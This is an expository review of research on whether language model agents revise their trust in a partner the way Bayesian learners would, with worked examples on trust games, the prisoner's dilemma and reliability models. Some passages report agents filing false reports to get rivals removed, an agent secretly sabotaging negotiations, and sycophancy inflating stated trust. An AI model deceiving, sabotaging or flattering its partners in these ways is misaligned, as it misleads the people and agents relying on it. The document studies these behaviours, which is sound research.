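# Do Language Model Agents Update Beliefs About a Partner's Reliability Like Bayesian Social Learners?

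## What is trust in a partner, and how can it be measured in a language model?

A language model agent is a language model that makes repeated decisions in a task, with a written history of the task in its prompt. Many agents work with a partner, which can be a person, another model or a scripted program. The agent observes the partner's behaviour and may have to rely on it. Over repeated interactions, the history becomes a record of that behaviour, which the agent can use to decide how much to rely on the partner next time. Do agents revise this judgement as probability theory prescribes, as people do, or in some other way?

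Suppose a teammate gives an agent figures for a budget. The agent can check a figure, which takes time, or use it unchecked, which risks an error in the total. The first eight figures are right, but the ninth is wrong. How confident should the agent be in the tenth, and should it start checking?

A teammate's reliability is the probability that it does what the agent counts on it to do, which determines what the agent should expect. Trust here means the agent's willingness to bear a risk that depends on the teammate, and it affects whether the agent checks the teammate's work. An agent that puts a teammate's reliability at 90% may still check every figure rather than trust the teammate, because a wrong total would be a disaster.

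A Bayesian social learner treats its partner's reliability as unknown and updates its estimate from the partner's behavior using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. "Social learning" here means learning about other people or models. Economists also use the term for inferring facts about the world from what other people do, as when a tourist chooses the fuller of two restaurants.

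### Learning without a change to the model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. In the experiments that follow, nobody retrains the model between rounds, so its weights are the same after the teammate's ninth answer as after the eighth, and only the prompt changes. The model computes each new word from all the text before it, so it can make a different decision when the prompt records a failure, a process called in-context updating.

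An agent's memory of a partner is therefore whatever text the experimenter or the agent has put in the prompt. The model in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the researchers insert the whole relevant history at every step. The simplest form of memory is a full transcript. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) give the agent the rules of a game, then one line per round with both players' moves and the agent's points. A Bayesian learner could work out everything it needs from such a prompt.

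The alternative is a running summary that the agent keeps rewriting. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, uses one to carry an agent's experience of its teammates from game to game. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents play Avalon, a game of hidden roles, and after each game they write observations about every other player for use in later games. Summaries keep the prompt short, but they lose information. A transcript of the budget case has nine entries in order, eight of them right. A summary might read "usually accurate, one recent error" or "careless with figures", and every later judgement starts from that wording. If an agent with a summary then departs from Bayes' rule, the cause may be how it wrote the summary or how it used it, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

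Even with transcripts, the experimenter has to decide how much to show. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of past rounds agents could see from 0 to 80. In one repeated game, the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length mostly restored cooperation, which suggests that the decline came from the contents of the record rather than its length. But all the players in a game ran on the same model with the same window, so a longer window also changed the partner's behavior. This makes it hard to attribute the 20.6% to how one agent interprets one record.

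The layout of the record seems to matter less. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, presented game histories as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. These changes shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 percentage points and had no statistically significant effect on the three other models they tested. Rewording the description of the agent's own character had a far larger effect, 75.2 points for GPT-5.2. Neither kind of change adds evidence about the partner, so neither would alter a Bayesian learner's estimate of the partner.

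### The trust game

Much of the evidence comes from two games. In the trust game, the agent holds $10 and decides how much of it to send to the partner. The experimenter triples whatever the agent sends. The partner then chooses how much of the tripled sum to return, and may keep it all. If the agent sends $6, the partner receives $18. Should the partner return $9, the agent ends with $13; should the partner return nothing, the agent ends with $4. In general, an agent that sends X dollars and gets back a fraction f of the tripled sum finishes with

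10 − X + 3fX dollars,

so sending pays only if f is greater than one third.

People send and return money in this game, although a purely selfish partner would return nothing and an agent that foresaw this would send nothing. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) had 32 pairs of anonymous students play the game once. According to EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, 30 of the 32 senders sent some money, $5.16 on average, and on average they got back slightly less than they had sent.

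*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of language models playing the trust game. The researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several smaller models 53 invented characters to play, and asked each how much money it would send and what beliefs, desires and intentions lay behind the choice. Most sent some money. The researchers also ran a repeated version, in which the same two players meet round after round and the sender starts each round with the same sum. In 14 of 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents, the share of money returned stayed fairly steady, much as it does among people. This does not show that GPT-4 learned about its partner, because both players were GPT-4 and neither was scripted to become unreliable, so the sender had little to learn.

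### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the other game, the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Experiments with agents, including those by Ye and colleagues and in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), commonly use the following points, with the agent's score first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
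| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the partner does, the agent scores more in that round by defecting (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). The same is true for the partner. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, the dilemma depends on the order of the four payoffs, and the exact numbers can vary. The "Trust Game" in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a model's "trust game" score may come from a different game. In a standard trust game only the sender can be exploited, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both players can.

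Repetition gives the players a reason to cooperate, because a partner can respond to what the agent did before. Four simple strategies come up constantly, often as scripts for the partner:

- Always cooperate and always defect do what their names suggest, whatever the agent does.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the agent's previous move.
- The grim strategy cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

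Models can behave like these scripts without being told to. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, as a grim player would.

Scripted partners are useful because the experimenter knows their true strategy and can compare it with what the agent seems to have concluded. The agent also has a reason to identify the strategy, because it determines whether cooperating or defecting earns more. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points and one that always defects earns 14 (5 in the first round, then 1 in each of the other nine). Against a partner that always cooperates, the same two policies earn 30 and 50 points.

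After eight rounds of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, however, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim partners have identical records. The agent can learn more only by defecting, and if the partner is grim, a single defection ends cooperation for good. With the teammate and the budget, the agent can observe the answers without affecting them, but here the partner's behavior depends partly on the agent's, so the partner's reliability may be undefined until we specify what the agent does.

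### Stated beliefs, decoded beliefs and costly choices

Researchers can look for learning in what an agent says, in what they can decode from the model's internal activity, or in what the agent chooses when the choice requires giving something up.

The easiest way to measure an agent's trust in a partner is to ask. After each round of the game in *When Agents Lie* (2026), the agent reads what every player announced and then did, and gives each player a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short written assessment. In one example, all five players announce the cheap option and one of them then picks the expensive one. A drop in that player's score would show that the agent had noticed, but not whether its trust had fallen by the right amount, because Bayes' rule deals in probabilities and a step from 3 to 2 doesn't correspond to any defined change in probability. To compare the agent's updates with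 Bayes' rule, the experimenter has to ask for a probability.

A model also has nothing at stake when it answers questions about trust, and its answers can change for reasons unrelated to its partner's reliability. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, had pairs of models make three turns of small talk, then gave one model in each pair a psychological questionnaire about its trust in the other. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 expressed considerably more trust in their partner after the chat, though the partner had done nothing to earn it. The researchers suspect that part of the effect is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell others what they want to hear.

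Decoding looks for information about the partner in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, instead of relying on the model's own account. Sobotka and colleagues ran many games in which they knew the opponent's strategy and recorded the activations at the last word before the model chose its move. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the strategy from those activations. They did not change the model's weights, and they tested the probe on games it had not seen. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can use it on open models such as Llama 3.1 but not on GPT-5.

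A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. As a check, the researchers also fitted the same kind of formula directly to the moves listed in the prompt. It recovered the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, because estimating a fixed strategy is close to counting how often each move occurred. For harder targets, such as which of two types of opponent the agent was facing, the formula stayed near chance. A probe that recovers a partner's plain success rate may therefore show little more than that the model retains the record in some form.

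Measuring trust through choices has the advantage that the agent can lose by them. Such measures include how much an agent sends in a trust game, whether it cooperates, and, in Chen's study, how often it pays to check a teammate's work. The results can differ from what agents say. When Buyl and colleagues compared 24 ways of building rapport, those that raised faith on the questionnaire most tended to raise investment in a $1,000 game least (a correlation of −0.54). But all 24 relied on friendly talk or a claimed relationship, and none gave the agent a record of successes and failures, so the study doesn't show whether the measures would diverge as much when the agent has real evidence.

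### Why a choice does not reveal a belief

A model can make the same choice from very different beliefs about its partner, even when it has something to lose, so its choices alone are not enough to measure trust.

Generosity is the best-studied reason why people send money without trusting their partner to return it. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, asked senders in Russia, South Africa and the United States how much they expected to get back. Of those who sent money, 38% expected less than they were sending, so their transfers weren't a sign of confidence in their partner. The economist James Cox separated generosity from trust by removing the partner's power to return anything. EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* reports that 19 of his 30 senders still gave money. In the three-country study, though, expectations accounted for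 most of the variation in how much people sent.

Xie and colleagues made Cox's comparison with GPT-4. When money could come back, people sent $6.0 on average and GPT-4 sent $6.9. When it could not, people sent $3.6 and GPT-4 sent $6.3. Both sent less when no return was possible, and the researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 anticipates a return as people do. But GPT-4 sent only $0.6 less, compared with $2.4 less for people, so most of GPT-4's apparent trust did not depend on the prospect of repayment.

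The opposite error can occur in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, whatever the agent itself does. In a single round, cooperating earns the agent 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more points on average, and this difference grows as the agent becomes more confident that its partner will cooperate. An agent that is 90% sure of cooperation expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. If it defects, an observer may conclude that it distrusts its partner, when it is exploiting a partner it considers dependable.

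Attitudes to risk also make it harder to infer an agent's estimate of its partner from its choice. In another game that Xie and colleagues used, the agent can keep a safe $10 or rely on the partner, which yields $15 if the partner honors the trust and $8 if not. Relying on the partner earns more on average than keeping the $10 once the chance of being honored exceeds 2/7, about 29%. A cautious agent might require 50%. Whatever the threshold, the choice shows only whether the agent's estimate is above or below it. If the budget agent keeps using its teammate's figures after the ninth one proves wrong, it may have ignored the error, or it may have lowered its estimate from 95% to 85% and still see no need to check.

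Experimenters can remove some of this ambiguity by comparing the agent with a memoryless baseline, which is the same model in the same task without the record of earlier games. A model that is generous or cautious by habit should be so in both conditions, so a difference between them reflects the record. To learn how far the agent's estimate of its partner's reliability has moved, researchers need a stated or decoded probability alongside the choice, or a series of choices at different stakes that brackets the point where the agent stops relying on its partner.

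## What would a Bayesian learner conclude from a partner's record?

To judge whether an agent reacts too strongly to a partner's failure, we need to know how strongly it should react. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule only after specifying what the learner believed beforehand and what produces the partner's behavior. The answer varies a good deal with those assumptions, and some reactions that look like bias are what the rule requires.

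### Counting successes and failures

Return to the teammate whose first eight budget figures were right and whose ninth was wrong. Suppose each figure is right with the same unknown probability θ, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The learner begins with a prior, its belief about which values of θ are likely before it sees any figures. After seeing some, it holds a posterior, which Bayes' rule gives as

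P(θ | record) ∝ P(record | θ) × P(θ).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of this record if the true reliability were θ. Each success contributes a factor of θ and each failure a factor of 1 − θ, so a record with s successes and f failures has likelihood θ^s (1 − θ)^f.

The arithmetic is easiest if the prior has a similar form. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). Multiplying it by the likelihood adds the exponents, and the result is another beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + f). To update, the learner just adds the successes to a and the failures to b. Its expectation that the next figure will be right is the mean of the distribution:

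(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli model, a Bernoulli trial being any event with two possible outcomes.

A Beta(1, 1) prior treats every value of θ as equally likely, so a learner with this prior expects the first figure to be right with probability 0.5. After eight correct figures, the learner's belief is Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.90. The mean stays below 1 because an imperfect teammate can also get eight in a row right. One with a true reliability of 0.85 does so 27% of the time. The wrong ninth figure changes the belief to Beta(9, 2) and lowers the mean to 9/11, or 0.818.

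*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this calculation for rating buyers and sellers in online markets. In its example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a rating of 0.8. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) points out that the prediction depends only on the numbers of successes and failures. A learner that predicts this way, here called a counting learner, would also have ended at 0.818 if the teammate had got its first figure wrong and the next eight right.

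### Why trust falls faster than it recovers

After the error, the teammate has to get nine more figures right before the counting learner's expectation returns to 0.90, when the distribution is Beta(18, 2). The learner gives the failure no special weight, even though offsetting it takes nine successes.

To see why, write m for the learner's current expectation and n for the sum of the two numbers in its beta distribution. Let x be 1 if the next figure is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formula for the mean then rearranges to

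new expectation = m + (x − m) / (n + 1).

The term x − m is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. The fraction 1/(n + 1) is the learning rate, the share of that error the learner adds to its expectation.

After eight successes, m is 0.90 and n is 10, so the learning rate is 1/11 whether the ninth figure is right or wrong. A right figure gives a prediction error of 0.10 and raises the expectation by 0.009, to 0.909. A wrong figure gives an error of −0.90 and lowers the expectation by 0.082, to 0.818. The drop is nine times as large as the rise because a failure is nine times as far from what the learner expected.

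A counting learner with expectation m needs m/(1 − m) successes to return to that expectation after one failure. This number rises with the expectation, from one success at 0.50 to nine at 0.90 and 19 at 0.95, but doesn't depend on how much evidence the learner already has.

The large drops and small rises also cancel out on average. At 0.90 the learner expects nine small rises for every large drop, and 0.9 × 0.0091 equals 0.1 × 0.0818. This must hold for any Bayesian learner, because one that expected its estimate to rise or fall on average would already have reason to change it.

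A steep fall and a slow recovery therefore do not show that an agent overweights bad news. To show that, an experimenter has to calculate the agent's learning rates by dividing each change in its expectation by the prediction error behind it. If an agent at 0.90 moves to 0.909 after a success but to 0.75 after a failure, its learning rates are 0.09 and 0.17. This agent is updating asymmetrically, which a counting learner would not do.

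Someone might still count failures more heavily for reasons other than accuracy. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated markets in which agents could report competitors for breaking the rules, and some agents filed false reports to get rivals removed. The researchers scored each reporter's reliability with a Beta(2, 1) prior, which gives an initial score of two thirds. If valid and false reports count equally, an agent that files half of each keeps a score near 0.5 indefinitely. Counting each false report three times lowers the score to 0.25. If each successive false report counts more than the last, that agent's score keeps falling. This escalating version did better than equal counting in 10 of 12 settings.

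But the chance that this agent's next report is valid is still 0.5. A score of 0.25 is a useful penalty for a system facing dishonest reporters, but a learner who took it as the probability of a valid report would be mistaken.

### How evidence and priors slow learning

The learning rate, 1/(n + 1), falls as the record grows. For a learner that starts from Beta(1, 1), the rate is 1/3 at the first observation, and a failure there lowers the expectation from 0.50 to 0.33. At the ninth observation, the rate is 1/11. After 98 straight successes, it is 1/101, and a failure lowers the expectation only from 0.99 to 0.98. An agent that reacts less to a failure in round 99 than to one in round 9 may therefore be updating as a Bayesian learner would.

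A strong prior has the same effect as a long record. A learner with a Beta(9, 1) prior and one with a Beta(90, 10) prior both expect the partner to succeed with probability 0.90. After one failure, the first learner's estimate falls to 0.818 and the second's only to 0.891, because the second prior carries as much weight as about a hundred observed outcomes. An agent might have a strong prior if its prompt described the partner as a well-tested tool, or if its training data contained many reliable partners of the same kind.

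This is a problem for experiments that ask an agent only for a probability. The two learners give the same probability before the failure, so the experimenter can't use it to work out how far each should revise its estimate afterward. The experimenter also needs to ask a further question, such as how sure the agent is of its estimate, or observe a series of updates and infer the strength of the prior from them.

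A learner's initial trust also affects how soon it recognizes a bad partner. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 deals in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent agreement. In one comparison, agents running on Grok-4.1-Fast started with a trust score of either 0.1 or 0.9 for everyone. Those that started at 0.1 singled out the saboteur 14.1 percentage points more often. An agent that starts with high trust has to lower the saboteur's score further, and by more than it lowers the others.

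### Giving old evidence less weight

So far we have assumed that a partner's reliability is fixed, but real partners change. A software tool gets an update, a colleague gets tired, and a cheat may behave well until there is something worth stealing. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. A counting learner would have treated those honest sales as evidence that the painting was genuine.

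Jøsang and Ismail deal with change by adding a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1. Before each new outcome is added, the learner multiplies its old totals by λ:

S ← λS + x and F ← λF + (1 − x).

Here S and F are the running totals of successes and failures, and the expectation is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2). With λ = 1, past outcomes don't fade, so the learner is a counting learner again. With λ = 0, only the latest outcome matters.

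The order of right and wrong figures now matters. With λ = 0.9, the learner's expectation is 0.754 after eight right figures followed by a wrong one, but 0.824 after a wrong figure followed by eight right ones, because the older error has less weight. A counting learner's expectation would be 0.818 in both cases.

Smaller values of λ make the learner's estimates much more changeable. In an example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, λ is 0.5 and the partner has succeeded five times. The forgetful learner estimates the probability of another success at 0.75, compared with 0.86 for a counting learner. After one failure, the forgetful learner's estimate falls to just under 0.5, and the counting learner's falls to 0.75.

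Forgetting also limits how confident the learner can become. Sarker and colleagues used the beta reputation system in some of their negotiations. The language model counted each counterpart's favorable and unfavorable actions, and ordinary code updated the trust score with λ = 0.9. Each negotiation added at most one unit of evidence, so the total stayed below 1/(1 − λ), or 10 units. The trust score therefore stayed between 1/12 and 11/12, however long or consistent the counterpart's record was.

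That ceiling exists because the formula adds back the prior's 1 and 2 at full strength every time. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that shrinks the prior along with the evidence. Its learner can approach certainty, and the learning rate settles at 1 − λ instead of falling toward zero. With λ = 0.9, each new outcome eventually moves the expectation by a tenth of the prediction error, however long the record. Many models of human learning also have a constant learning rate.

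Jøsang and Ismail say that λ should reflect how quickly the partner is likely to change. ElSalamouny and colleagues found little in the literature on how to choose its value on that basis. They cite one suggestion, λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the partner's behavior stays the same, but it comes with no method for estimating m. Their larger objection is that forgetting is an ad hoc fix. They argue that if the partner can change, the learner should have an explicit model of how it changes and apply Bayes' rule to that model.

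### A partner that switches between two states

They propose a hidden Markov model. The partner is always in one of several states, each with its own success rate, and it moves between states with fixed probabilities. The learner sees the successes and failures but never the state. In one of their examples, the partner has a good state that it leaves 1% of the time and a less stable bad state in which it fails 95% of the time. Such a partner produces long runs of mostly successes, broken by shorter runs of mostly failures.

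In a version with round numbers, the partner succeeds 95% of the time in its good state and 30% of the time in its bad state. The learner begins 80% sure that the partner is in the good state. After each game, the partner has a small probability of switching to the other state, which is the same in both directions.

The learner updates in two steps. Suppose the partner fails in game 1. A failure has probability 0.70 in the bad state and 0.05 in the good one, so the probability that the partner was in the bad state rises from 0.20 to

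(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.78.

The learner then allows for a switch before game 2. If the chance of a switch is 2%, the probability of the bad state becomes 0.78 × 0.98 + 0.22 × 0.02, or about 0.77.

Two partners each fail twice in 11 games, one in games 1 and 2 and the other in games 1 and 5. The table compares the learner's probability that each partner is in the bad state just before each game, for switching chances of 2% and 10%.

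| Before game | Fails in 1 and 2 (2%) | Fails in 1 and 5 (2%) | Fails in 1 and 2 (10%) | Fails in 1 and 5 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
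| 9 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| **Average before successes** | **0.36** | **0.32** | **0.32** | **0.37** |

The bottom row shows the average over the nine games in which the partner succeeds. On average, adjacent failures cause more suspicion when switching is rare, and spread-out failures cause more when it is more common.

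With a 2% switching chance, two failures in a row leave the learner almost certain that the partner is in the bad state and likely to stay there, so it takes several successes to reverse that belief. With a 10% chance, the learner can never be more than 90% sure that the partner will be in the bad state in the next game. In this case, a second failure right after the first adds little, because the learner is already suspicious. A failure in game 5, after its suspicion has faded, makes the learner suspicious again.

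Chen used these schedules for a scripted teammate and also measured suspicion over the games in which the teammate was right. Agents stayed suspicious for far longer after adjacent failures than after spread-out ones. Chen argues that an evidence-counting learner would not do this, because the spread-out schedule has the same number of failures and its last failure is more recent.

The calculation weakens that argument, since a Bayesian who thinks switching is rare shows a difference in the same direction. A plain counting learner does too, to a lesser degree. Starting from Beta(1, 1), its expected chance of failure averages 0.42 before the successes on the adjacent schedule and 0.39 on the spread one. Its estimates for the two partners differ at first because it has seen both failures by game 3 on the adjacent schedule but only one on the spread schedule. From game 6 onward, the estimates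 are identical. The direction of the effect Chen describes is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule, but its size still needs explaining, because the effect is large and the calculated differences are small.

The switching model also changes how many successes it takes to offset a failure. Each failure multiplies the odds that the partner is in the bad state by 14 (0.70/0.05), and each success divides them by a little over 3 (0.95/0.30). Ignoring the chance that the partner changes state between observations, two or three successes offset one failure, whereas a counting learner with a reliability estimate of 0.90 needs nine.

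### When the partner responds to the agent

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the partner's cooperation depends on how the agent plays, so a Bayesian learner should try to infer the partner's strategy from its moves.

A Bayesian learner can keep two tallies of its partner's behavior instead of one. *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) describes a Bayesian player that assumes its opponent cooperates with probability p after the player has cooperated, and with probability q after the player has defected. The player starts with a uniform prior over both probabilities, so its posterior consists of two beta distributions, each with its own count. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, the player has seen seven responses to cooperation, all of them cooperative, and the expected value of p is 8/9. The expected value of q is still 0.5 because the player has seen no responses to defection.

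*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) extends the idea to games in which a shared resource has two possible states. The player must then learn four probabilities, two for each state.

In both cases the learner assumes that the opponent has a fixed strategy. But an opponent who is also a Bayesian player changes its behavior as it learns, and *Inferring to C or not to C* notes that the learner's beliefs then have no true strategy to converge on. The same problem arises when two language model agents play each other.

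A learner can instead start from a list of candidate strategies. One of the programmed players in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* keeps a probability for each of tit-for-tat, grim, always cooperate and always defect. Suppose a learner thinks its partner is equally likely to be playing tit-for-tat or grim, and that either kind of partner makes the opposite of its intended move 5% of the time. The partner cooperates for eight rounds and defects in the ninth. What should the learner expect in round 10?

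If the learner has cooperated throughout, neither strategy called for a defection, so the partner's defection must have been a slip. Both strategies call for cooperation in round 10, so the learner should expect it with probability 0.95.

But suppose the learner defected in round 8 and went back to cooperating in round 9. Both strategies call for the partner to defect in round 9. In round 10, a tit-for-tat player copies the learner's return to cooperation, while a grim player never cooperates again except by mistake. The learner should expect cooperation in round 10 with probability 0.50, and either move by the partner will leave the learner 95% sure of one strategy or the other.

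In both cases, the partner cooperated eight times and defected once. A learner that only counts moves would estimate the chance of cooperation at 0.818 each time, which is too low in one case and much too high in the other.

Without the allowance for slips, the unprovoked defection would be impossible under both strategies, and Bayes' rule could not be applied. Game theorists call such slips noise. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, define the noise level as the probability of an accident, such as a player cooperating when it had chosen to defect. Noise is a problem for tit-for-tat because, when two players copy each other, a single slip can lead to many rounds of retaliation. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss two remedies that don't require the player to work out what the partner intended: generosity, which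 lets some defections go unpunished, and contrition, which means accepting punishment for one's own slip without retaliating.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a learner that infers how much a partner values other players' payoffs. A selfish partner values only its own payoff, an altruistic one values everyone's equally, and a reciprocator values another player's payoff in proportion to how likely it thinks that player is to be a reciprocator too. The learner is itself a reciprocator. Its prior assigns a probability of 0.5 to the partner being one as well and splits the rest equally between the other two types.

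In one of their games, a player can pay 1 to give another player 3, or keep the money. Suppose Bob is the learner and Alice keeps the money. With the three types above and a 5% chance of a slip, Bob's probability that Alice is selfish rises from 0.25 to 0.86, because a reciprocator or an altruist would normally have given. But if Bob had earlier refused to give to Alice, a reciprocator would have concluded that he was probably selfish and refused in return. Alice's refusal then raises the probability that she is selfish only to 0.33, and the probability that she is a reciprocator rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

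For this to work, Bob has to keep track of what Alice believes about him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless regress (what Bob thinks Alice thinks Bob thinks) by having the players reason from events they both know they have seen. In their simulations, the learner identified selfish partners quickly but took longer to tell reciprocators from altruists, since both cooperate with a cooperative partner.

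### What a test of an agent has to specify

Suppose an agent has watched a partner succeed eight times and fail once, and now puts the probability of success next time at 0.75. A counting learner with a uniform prior would put it at 0.82, so by that standard the agent has overreacted to the failure. But a learner with a forgetting factor of 0.9 also gives 0.75, as does one that allows for a 2% chance of switching. An experimenter who can choose the prior and the model afterwards can make almost any answer look Bayesian.

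The experimenter therefore has to fix these things in advance and tell the agent about them. The agent needs a prior, meaning what kinds of partner it might meet and how common each kind is. It needs to know whether a partner's reliability can change, and how often. It also needs a likelihood, meaning how probable each observation is for each kind of partner. The likelihood is hard to specify because the agent may not observe success and failure directly. In Chen's game, agents never see that a teammate's answer was wrong and have to infer it from conflicting endorsements or a failed attempt to escape. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out that even a clear success with guidance is limited evidence of how a partner would do alone.

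An agent may not believe what the prompt says about its partners, or may not use it. Researchers can also ask the agent for its own prior and likelihoods and check whether its posterior follows from them. This tests the agent's consistency without assuming that its starting beliefs were correct.

If the test measures choices, the experimenter must also fix the payoffs. Suppose checking a budget figure takes one minute, and the agent always finds out later whether the figure was right. A counting learner with a uniform prior should check whenever it expects to lose more than one minute by not checking. If an uncaught error takes eight minutes to fix, the learner should check the first six figures and then stop. The teammate's mistake in the ninth figure raises the expected loss from 0.8 minutes to about 1.5, so the learner should start checking again and stop after five more correct figures.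 If an error takes four minutes to fix, the learner should check only the first two figures, and the mistake should not make it resume. If an error takes an hour to fix, the learner should still be checking every figure when the mistake occurs.

In two of these three cases, the failure has no observable effect. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* addresses this by specifying how each partner is generated, what the agent observes and what each action costs. It can then compute the best policy for a Bayesian learner and compare the agent's decisions with it, including whether the agent pays for information that could not change its actions.

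## How do people revise their trust in a partner?

People who play the trust game repeatedly with the same partner learn to send more to a partner who returns a lot and less to one who returns little. Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, pooled 404 measurements of this learning from 68 studies with 8,285 participants. They defined trust learning as the change in the amount sent between the first round and the last, measured in standard deviations so that studies with different stakes are comparable. A positive value means that trust grew.

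The partner's return rate, the share of the multiplied money that the partner gave back, mattered far more than anything else. Its coefficient was 2.95, so a partner who returns half of the money instead of a quarter should raise trust learning by about 0.74 standard deviations. In the pooled estimates for all the studies, trust holds steady when a partner with no particular reputation returns about 42%. In a game that triples the money, sending is profitable when the partner returns more than 33%, so people seem to lose trust in some partners who are still worth trusting. Part of the gap between 33% and 42% may come from the last rounds of games between two real people, when players send less because they have few or no rounds left together.

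Participants' age and gender and the number of rounds had no significant effect, but a partner's bad moral reputation did. In the 13 studies that manipulated the partner's reputation before the game, the coefficient for the return rate was 3.34 for partners with a neutral reputation or none and 1.16 for partners with a bad one. A Bayesian learner could behave the same way, even though the behavior looks like prejudice. People who wrongly trust a partner soon discover the mistake, but people who expect a partner to cheat keep their money, and in many versions of the game they then never find out what the partner would have done.

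One of the two checks suggested publication bias, so the effects may be somewhat inflated. The measure also uses only the first and last rounds, so it doesn't show how people's choices change in between. To study that, researchers fit a learning rule to each person's whole sequence of choices.

### A learning rule with a fixed rate

The usual rule comes from research on conditioning, where Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed it in 1972. After each round, the learner changes its expectation p by a fraction α of the prediction error:

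new p = p + α(x − p),

where x is 1 if the partner returned the money and 0 if not. Unlike the counting learner's rate, α does not fall as the record grows.

A Rescorla-Wagner learner with α = 0.2 and a starting expectation of 0.50 reaches 0.92 after the teammate's eight correct budget figures and drops to 0.73 after the wrong one. The counting learner's expectation drops less, from 0.90 to 0.82. The difference is larger after a longer record. If the first mistake comes after 98 correct figures, the Rescorla-Wagner learner's expectation falls from almost 1 to 0.80, while the counting learner's barely changes.

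A fixed learning rate suits a partner whose reliability drifts at a steady pace. A Bayesian learner that accounts for the drift starts with a high rate, which settles at the level where new evidence offsets the fading value of the old. From then on, its predictions nearly match those of a fixed-rate learner. Their predictions differ in the early rounds, when the Bayesian should learn faster, and over long records with a stable partner, when it should learn more slowly. They also differ if the partner's reliability starts to drift faster or more slowly.

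To turn expectations into choices, researchers commonly use a softmax rule, which makes the better option more likely without making it certain. For a choice between sharing and keeping money,

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_share − V_keep) / T)).

Each V is the expected payoff of an option. The temperature, T, measures how random the choices are. When T is near zero, the person almost always takes the option with the higher expected payoff, and when T is very high, they choose each option about equally often.

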